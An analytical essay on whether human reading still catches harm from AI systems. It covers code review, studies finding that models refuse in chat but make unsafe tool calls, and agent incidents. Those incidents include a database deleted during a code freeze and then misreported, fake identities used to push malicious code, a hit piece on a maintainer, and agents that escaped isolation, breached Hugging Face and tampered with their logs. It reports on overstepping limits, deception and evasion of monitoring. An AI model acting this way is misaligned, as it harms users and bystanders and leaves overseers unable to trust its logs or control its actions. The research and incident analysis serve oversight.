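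Neither figure measures how much protection a reader would have provided. Deng and colleagues didn't audit comparable applications written by people, and an equally close audit might find many flaws in those too. They also identified vibe-coded projects by how much of the code AI had written, so some owners may have read the code.

Their audit does show what automatic review can contribute. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws and confirmed 56% of them. An owner who ran the same audits would have received about six real warnings and five false ones. Someone who can tell the real warnings from the false ones could manage that list, but many people who build applications this way have little programming experience.

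Reading doesn't guarantee security either. In an early experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), which Rahman and colleagues summarise, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident in it. In a more recent experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes. The developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Whether they were told that an AI or a human had written the code made no detectable difference.

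### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. In their more cautious analysis, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

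The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number without any human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so these records can't show how closely people looked.

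He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly.

The revert rate counts only some faults. If a change crashes the website, a colleague may revert it within minutes. But if a change lets customers read each other's invoices, nobody may notice for a year, and a developer will then probably fix it with a new pull request, which doesn't count as a revert. He et al. acknowledge that the rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but could not tell whether the bugs were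 old or came from the new AI-written code.

When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have taken it at least as seriously as other code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. The company seems to have been short of reviewers' time.

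### Whether reading was ever the main check

Some programmers think that losing line-by-line review matters less than it seems, because reading was never the main source of software quality. This view is older than coding agents. *Code reviews do not find bugs*, a paper that He and colleagues cite, was published in 2015.

Public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, give this view some support. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Human involvement was about as low for human-written code. In projects that received both kinds of pull request, they counted a person taking part in the review of about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

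However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. People may also review code without commenting, as *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) notes after finding no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests.

Bun's history also supports the view. People wrote the original and worked on it for years, yet it kept crashing and leaking memory. A compiler checks every line equally thoroughly, and Sumner argues that compiler errors prevent such faults better than a style guide that reviewers have to enforce.

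The opposite view is that reading was the only check on whether code did what people wanted. A test covers only what its author thought of, and a compiler can't check whether a program serves its purpose. Someone reading the code for a new payment page might notice that it saves customers' card numbers in a log, which nobody had asked for or thought to test for.

People can check a program by using it as well as by reading its code. Willison now values software that someone has used every day for two weeks above software with thorough tests and documentation, since an agent can produce those tests and documentation in half an hour. Using a program soon reveals a missing button or a wrong delivery charge, but rarely reveals that it saves card numbers or lets strangers open an invoice. Human readers are hardest to replace for finding faults of this second kind.

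The two views fit different kinds of work. Reading every line adds least when an old program and independent tests already define the right behaviour, as they did for Bun. It adds more when an agent builds something new that handles other people's money or private information. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. If an agent writes 2,000 lines a day, a developer who reads 400 lines an hour could check a fifth of them in an hour, starting with the code for logins, payments and personal data. She might still miss a dangerous line elsewhere, such as one in an error-handling file that writes card numbers to a log.

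## Whether refusals in text carry over to actions

The share of outputs that would do harm if carried out, *p* in the formula for harm, may rise when a model has tools. Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model to open a patient's full record without filing an access request. In a chat, the model writes that it can't help. This *refusal*, a statement in text that the model won't do what someone asked, protects the patient. If the same model can query the hospital's records, it may run the query, and the clerk wouldn't stop it because she wants the record.

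One plausible reason refusals might not carry over to actions is that developers teach models to refuse largely by rating their written replies. A tool call has a different format, so training that makes a model likely to reply "I can't help with that" to the clerk doesn't necessarily make it unlikely to send the database query.

Researchers test whether refusals carry over with matched designs, in which a model gets the same request in a plain chat and again with tools, and the two results are compared for each request. Without matching, a difference between a chat test and an agent test might only mean that the agent test used requests the model was more likely to comply with in either setting.

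### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request appears as a plain chat message, as an ordinary message to a model with tools, and as a message that presses a model with tools to comply. The harmful prompts form 384 matched sets of three.

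The tools imitate those an employer might provide, such as one that retrieves a patient's record and one that changes a student's grade. Each of the twenty tools has a fixed rule for whether a call is unsafe. A rule might flag a call that requests protected health information or omits a required approval ticket. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, so false alarms explain little of the result.

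*Conditioned divergence* is the share of requests refused in chat for which the model makes an unsafe tool call when it has tools:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools ÷ requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, a small open model, refused 75.3% of 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on 51.9% of those, or about 150. Command R 7B refused 66.7% in chat and made an unsafe call on only 9.8% of the requests it had refused.

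The published percentages also show what happened to the requests that each model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools | Not refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 95 | 59 (62%) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 217 | 88 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 92 | 44 (48%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 141 | 34 (24%) |
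| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 128 | 18 (14%) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts. This is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but differed greatly in how safely they used tools. Within each model, however, refusals in chat were somewhat informative, since all five models made unsafe calls less often on the requests they had refused.

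Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Conditioned divergence also counts only the requests that a model refused in chat and then acted on, and leaves out those it went along with in chat but did not act on. For Qwen, the total number of bad outputs probably rose, from at most 95 chat replies that weren't refusals to 209 unsafe tool calls. For Command R, it may have fallen, from up to 128 replies to 43 calls. By this rough count, tools increased bad outputs for Qwen and Llama and reduced them for the other three models. The count is rough because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, and a model may fail to make a harmful call only because it uses tools badly. The experiment shows that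 refusals often don't carry over to actions, but it doesn't show that *p* always rises.

A refusal in chat is also ambiguous. A model without tools can't open a patient's record, so when it replies "I can't do that", it may be declining on principle or just stating a fact. Gupta and colleagues count any reply that declines the request as a refusal, so some of the 289 refusals may have come from inability. If a model that refused for that reason then gained the tool and used it, it would wrongly appear to have abandoned a principle.

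### Whether the tools or the wording make the difference

The prompts for models with tools also name the tools to use, while the chat prompts don't. A request to "use the patient record tool" nudges the model more than a request for information about a patient does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design changes both the wording and the access to tools, so it can't separate their effects.

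Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the request fixed and changed its context in steps. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents, and compared only requests that don't hint at a particular tool. The table shows how often four of their eight open models refused at each step.

| Model | Plain chat | Told it is an agent, but given no tools | Given tools, but told to answer in words | Told to carry out the request with a tool |
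|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words. Over the whole sequence, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points.

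This largely answers the objection about naming tools. The last step is harder to interpret because it adds an order to comply as well as a means of complying, and a chat model told firmly to answer in full might also refuse less. The drop in refusals at the previous step is therefore the better estimate of the effect of tools alone. That drop is smaller, though still large for some models.

Rodríguez and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, which still allowed the researchers to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones when tools were present. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. It seems that the clerk's request registered as improper in both settings, and that the threshold for refusal was higher when the models could act on it.

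### The refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues examined the same question by measuring a signal associated with refusal and trying to restore it. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction, *r*. A prompt's *refusal signal* is how far its numbers extend in that direction:

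*s* = *x* · *r*

In every model except Llama, the signal was weaker when a harmful request came with tools than when it came in a chat. In all five models, unsafe calls were more common when the signal was weak. In a random pair of prompts, one that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first would have the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value in chat. For example, if a request had a signal of 10 in chat and 4 with tools, they added 6 in the direction *r* and let the model continue. The reset stopped 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It stopped 90% of Gemma's, although Gemma made few unsafe calls without it. Llama's result is the least certain, because its rate of unsafe calls before any change ranges from 29%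 to 61% across the paper's analyses.

When resetting the signal worked, it was mostly because the model stopped using a tool at all. Of the calls that models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than whether its calls are safe. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls from Mistral and Llama also removed 87% to 90% of their benign ones.

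The effect may be modest because refusal depends on more than one direction, so restoring a single number repairs only part of it. The direction also may not produce refusals in every model. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, when they should have refused less often if it produced their refusals. In those two models, it may instead reflect how harmful a request looks.

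If writing a refusal and withholding a tool call were entirely separate skills, training one would not improve the other. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this on seven small open models that could fetch a web page. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

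Three of the models then called the tool far less often on new harmful requests, with drops of 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and still used it on at least 94.9% of benign ones. The other four either became less willing to use the tool on benign requests or produced garbled calls. Nawal and colleagues ran the training once per model and describe the study as a pilot. The results suggest that teaching a model to refuse in words can change what it does, but that a developer would have to check the model's calls to know whether it had.

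### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse and act in the same run. In one of Gupta's examples, Gemma-3-27B was asked for a privileged legal file. It wrote that it had only simulated the search and would not run it without approval, but its output contained the tool call for that search. A person who read only the reply would have thought the model had refused.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. In February 2026, they tested six models then at or near the frontier, in 17,420 usable runs across medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most of the harmful requests used known ways of getting round a model's safety training, and some simply asked for restricted data. The models had tools in every run, so the study compares what a model said with what it did in the same run, not agents with chat.

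The researchers scored actions and text separately, recording whether the model tried to make a forbidden call and whether its final message refused without revealing private data. They tested each model with neutral instructions, with instructions to check that an action was authorised, and with instructions that encouraged it to use tools. The table covers the harmful requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral instructions | No tool call of any kind, neutral instructions | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in words but acted, safety instructions |
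|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 73% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 57% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 38% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 60% | 4% |

The last column adds up to 219 cases, or about one in 20 of the harmful runs with safety instructions. The rate depends heavily on the instructions. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7%.

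Claude's high scores come mostly from making no tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as avoiding tools and point out that when the six models did use a tool under neutral instructions, each stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. But those percentages leave out the runs in which a model correctly held back, and making no call is the right response to most of these requests. To tell whether Claude showed good judgement or was generally reluctant to use tools, one would need to know how often it used them on the legitimate requests in the same study.

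Some of the 219 cases are weaker evidence because the researchers scored the last message, which came after the tool calls had finished. A model might have queried a database, seen that the results were private and declined to pass them on. That is still a breach, since the model should never have run the query, but it is different from announcing a refusal while carrying out the request. The difference hardly matters if the tool sends an email or a payment.

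The imitation tools returned everything the model asked for, without a login or any other obstacle. In four of the six settings, any call to a tool that reads the data counted as forbidden. The rules flagged 3.8% of the legitimate requests, and 14.2% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's figures probably make it look somewhat worse than it is. But the result doesn't depend on naming the tools in the prompt. Half of the prompts described only a goal, and leaving out the tool names made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose rate of forbidden calls was 10 percentage points lower on those prompts.

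In some runs, Claude recognized in its reasoning that a request was an attempt to manipulate it, but proceeded on the grounds that the access controls would stop anything improper. The controls did so in the run that Cartagena and Teixeira quote, but in other runs there were none. An agent that relies on a later check behaves somewhat like a chat model whose user will read the reply, except that the agent may be wrong about whether anyone or anything is checking.

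Blocking the forbidden calls made private data reach the final message less often, by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them, though the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. In the formula, the automatic check raised *c* without detectably changing *p*.

Other measurements of how often models refuse in text while still acting vary widely. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of their small models' harmful calls came with a written refusal. The refusal appeared in the same turn as the call, so it was probably not a reaction to the call's results. However, their tool could only read a web page. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 substantive tool calls that followed harmful requests. The model also refused or objected in 8.6% of these calls, though the share was 50% for Llama-4-Scout. In 86% of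 the calls, about ten times as many, the model simply complied.

A model's advance promises may be no better as evidence. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models committed strongly to following their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the promise never varied, it did not help predict in which runs the models would break their rules.

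### A $1,000 limit

In these experiments, the person making the request usually wants the harmful result. A rise in *p* would matter more for the comparison with chat if it also occurred with honest requests, because the people making them would want to stop the harm.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested such requests in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments to get around the cap. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received requests to move money, with and without a tool for doing so. Some requests were plain, and others called the payment an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed authority or described an emergency.

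In one example, the user wants to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model responds that this exceeds the limit, but with tools it sends $1,000 twice. A program that checks each payment against the limit would approve both, so an automatic check would have to add up related payments to detect the breach.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B in text |
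|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Called an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | 0% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The table shows the share of requests on which each model broke the rules. Only Llama complied perfectly without tools, although according to the abstract both models did. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, and for emergencies its rate was the same with tools as without. The tools made a large difference in several rows, but not in all.

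A more serious weakness of the comparison is that neither model could transfer anything without a tool, so the only way to break the rules in a chat was to recommend doing so. A clean record in chat could therefore reflect a lack of opportunity. A fairer chat test would have been to ask the models for the exact instructions a human cashier should follow, then count how many of those instructions broke the limit.

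Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the requests involving arithmetic but completed them in only 41%, and conclude that blocking had hidden many attempts. The gap may come from calculating both percentages over all 100 such requests, 50 with blocking on and 50 with it off. If Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 41 requests from each set, it would have made 82 attempts and completed only the 41 that were not blocked, even though it behaved the same way in both sets. Both models are also small or old by current standards, and the study covers a single task.

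### Newer models acting without supervision

Several tests from 2026 suggest that some newer models act far more safely than these. In *Lumen-bench*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls on harmful requests. As with Command R, the models may have been careful or merely reluctant to use tools, and *Lumen-bench* does not treat the absence of calls as proof of skill.

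*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated jobs in which going too far or acting too soon would be unsafe. In one job, a summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but the records list its fire inspection as still pending, and a simulated user presses the agent to close the case. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, while Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80%.

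Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than V3.2, so results from older models probably overstate the problem for their successors. Reminding the agents of their limits also helped most of them. But Jia and colleagues did not run the same cases in a chat, so a low score shows that a model acted well but not whether its actions matched what it would have said. GPT-5.4 also helped write the cases, played the user and served as the main judge, although other judges mostly agreed with it.

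The most favourable figures come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, and published in August 2026. It tested models against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking passwords or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times on each model.

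| Models | Without extra checks | With an automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. If 0.09% is the average over all three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 19.03% is 137 successes in 720. Attacks succeeded less often against the Claude models without any check than against GPT-5.6 Sol with one, which suggests that the model can matter more than the software around it.

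Anthropic paid for the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an earlier Claude model, which would normally make them more effective against Claude than against a competitor's model. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections each company builds into its products, so people using those products might see different rates. Zero successes in 720 attempts against a single model is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker who could keep adjusting the instructions to the new models might succeed more often.

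Prompt injection is also a different problem from the clerk's request. The hidden instructions come from a stranger and conflict with what the user wants, so a model can resist them by sticking to its task. That doesn't help with the clerk, who is the user and whose task requires opening the record. A model could score almost perfectly on prompt injection and still have a high conditioned divergence.

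Models also don't necessarily become more careful when their output has consequences. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether 17 leading models acted when they should and held back when they should. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models held back no more reliably when an action would change something than when it would only look something up. A person, by contrast, usually pauses longer before deleting a file than before opening one.

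If a developer tests refusals in chat on one set of requests and the safety of its agents on another, it can't tell from the two scores how many of the requests refused in chat the model would still refuse when given tools. The developer would have to give the same model the clerk's request in both settings and record whether the query ran.

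## Agent incidents and whether a reader would have stopped them

An unsafe call harms nobody in a test with simulated tools, but agents have also done damage, or tried to, on real systems. These incidents show which actions took effect, whether anyone could have read them first, what that person would have seen, and how long people took to notice.

### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an AI software development platform. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he came back to find that it had erased his database of business contacts. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the database was live.

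Lemkin had asked to read the model's changes before it made them. Screenshots described by SFist (2025) refer to an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But this was a request to the model, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

Lemkin would probably have stopped the deletion if the software had waited for his approval. Every change is wrong during a freeze, so he could have refused the command without understanding it. The wait would also have protected the data while he was away. Anthropic's testers had a harder task, because they had to pick out one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and they usually missed it.

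Checking afterwards worked less well. The agent wrote to Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a way to reverse database changes. Replit recovered the data. Lemkin also said the agent had generated fake reports and user data. Someone who reviews an action by asking the agent about it relies on an account that may be as faulty as the action.

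### Code that needed a maintainer's approval

A year later, a reader did stop the worst action in a series of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents 122 times on hacking challenges in simulated networks, with access to the open internet and with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

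Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions, though, were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

In that effort, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from another account.

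The maintainer had several advantages over someone answering a permission prompt. The code could not enter the project until a maintainer accepted it, so doing nothing was safe. The discussion was public, so a second person could object. The maintainer also had no stake in the agent finishing its task, whereas a user who sees a prompt usually wants the work done.

However, the maintainer could stop only the step that needed approval. By then the agent had opened accounts, posted comments, and tried to send real people messages and files that they, or their AI coding tools, might run. Looking up a project's maintainers, opening an account and writing a supportive comment all look harmless. The deception is obvious only to someone who knows that one agent controls all the accounts. AISI's staff could have learned this from the agent's log, but the maintainer couldn't see it.

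Nobody at AISI was monitoring the agents' behaviour during the runs. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of the 28th. The team started reading within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The team recognised the problem quickly once they knew from an alert where to look. Reading everything would have been much harder. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports more than 212,000 messages across 122 runs, or about 1,740 per run. At ten seconds a message, reading one run would take nearly five hours, and reading all of them would take about 590 hours.

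AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Mitchell reports that security specialists drew a similar lesson about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. Some processes may not have even that person. The agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them, and a project that lets an AI tool accept contributions might have had no maintainer to refuse them.

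### A post that nobody had to approve

In February 2026 another maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected an agent's contribution to Matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that he did so because the project was not accepting submissions from AI, and that the agent then allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him.

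Moth's personal blog post, *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*, reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw, that Shambaugh closed its pull request within 40 minutes, and that the attack appeared within hours. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and used it in the attack.

Shambaugh could refuse the code, but the agent could publish the post without his approval. Whoever ran the agent was best placed to read the post first. That person would have needed no technical knowledge to see the problem, because the post named a volunteer and attacked his motives. But reading it would have protected Shambaugh only if that person objected to it, and an outsider cannot easily rule out that they wanted such a post.

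### Notes that grew into a message board

The largest of these incidents began with steps that were easy to overlook. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' methods back to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on a server meant only for supplying software packages, asking other agents to upload the file.

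A person who saw only that note might well have ignored it. Other agents found such notes and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May they had used it to reach the internet against the rules of their environment, and a month later they had administrator control of the server.

Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

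The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders found the compromise the next day, took the server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In June, the responders suspected a problem and checked it, but the test continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. A reader who sees the evidence still has to judge how serious it is, and this kind of behaviour was new.

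### More than anyone could read

Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for ways to pass their test, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to some systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

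*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The number of actions alone would not have prevented a team of readers from reviewing them all. At eight seconds each, roughly the pace at which people answered prompts in Yan's experiment, the review would take 39 hours of reading.

Understanding the actions took far more reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

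Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, for about $400,000 in computing credits. They warn that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had tampered with the record of its own tool calls, so the transcript could show one command when a different one had run. The cases found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automatic scorer. But such tampering could also mislead a human reviewer, who has to assume that the log shows what happened.

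Even so, a reader would not have needed to see everything. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the material on the message board related to the attack. The messages were hard to interpret without context, so suppose a reader would have recognised only one in five of those that concerned the attack. Each message picked at random then has a 12% chance of alerting her. The chance that at least one of 30 does so is

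1 − 0.88³⁰ ≈ 98%.

Sampling works in this example because hundreds of agents were doing the same wrong thing. It would be nearly useless against one bad action among 17,600, since someone who read 1% of them would have a 1% chance of seeing it. A reader would also have had to know that the board existed and check it at the right time.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other models then analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, 12 days after they had got back onto the internet.

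OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own assessment of its system, made in hindsight, and an alert had already reached its staff in June without stopping the test. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this change may matter more than the monitoring.

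### Sorting the actions by what a reader could have seen

An incident can include actions that a reader would easily stop and others that she would miss, so the table classifies each action separately.

| Action | Person best placed to read it first | What that person would have seen | Would reading have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting Lemkin's database | Lemkin | A change during a freeze | Probably |
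| Proposing malicious code in the AISI tests | The project's maintainer | The code, with support from fake accounts | Yes, the maintainer refused it |
| Publishing the post about Shambaugh | The agent's owner | An attack on a named person | Probably, if the owner objected |
| Creating fake accounts in the AISI tests | AISI's staff | Searches, sign-ups and friendly comments | Perhaps not, if they judged each step alone |
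| Leaving the first notes on OpenAI's server | OpenAI's staff | A request for a missing file | Perhaps not |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff | Thousands of actions, some plainly wrong | Not by reading every action, but a sample might have |

Hindsight makes these readers look more reliable than they would have been. A person watching an agent for nine days would have seen the deletion command among a great many others, so Lemkin would have been less likely to refuse it than he seems when it is discussed alone.

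The Hugging Face agents' steps could also mislead a reader who saw them one at a time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Coding agents ordinarily explore systems, so an observer can see the problem only by knowing which system the agent is exploring and whose login it is using.

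In a chat, a person's slowness might have limited this attack more than her judgement. If a model had proposed the same 17,600 actions as text and she had carried out one a minute, she would have needed 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days. Hugging Face detected the real intrusion within days, so she would have completed only a small part of it by then, even if she had followed every instruction without question.

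### Which incidents become public

These cases can't show how often a reader prevents harm. If Lemkin had seen a prompt and refused the deletion, there would have been no lost database for newspapers to report. A user who approves a disastrous command may also blame herself and tell nobody. Actions that no one read may therefore be more common in published incidents than among agents' actions overall.

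Even a large collection of incidents can mislead if we don't know how many actions were taken under each kind of approval. In the reports about agents and users' files described earlier, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a poorly informed approval by the user. If ten times as many actions ran automatically as went through a prompt, automatic approval would have had the lower rate of reported incidents despite the higher count. For the same number of actions, there would have been 8 reports involving automatic approval and 31 involving a poorly informed one.

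AISI does report the total number of runs, and 10 of 122 is about 8%. That rate comes from a difficult hacking task with the usual filters turned off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents misbehaved in runs without the mistake too. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

OpenAI's test had comparable faults. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with its products' instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. The company stands to benefit from that result, but the result is still a reason not to assume that models misbehave as often in ordinary use as they did in the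 test.

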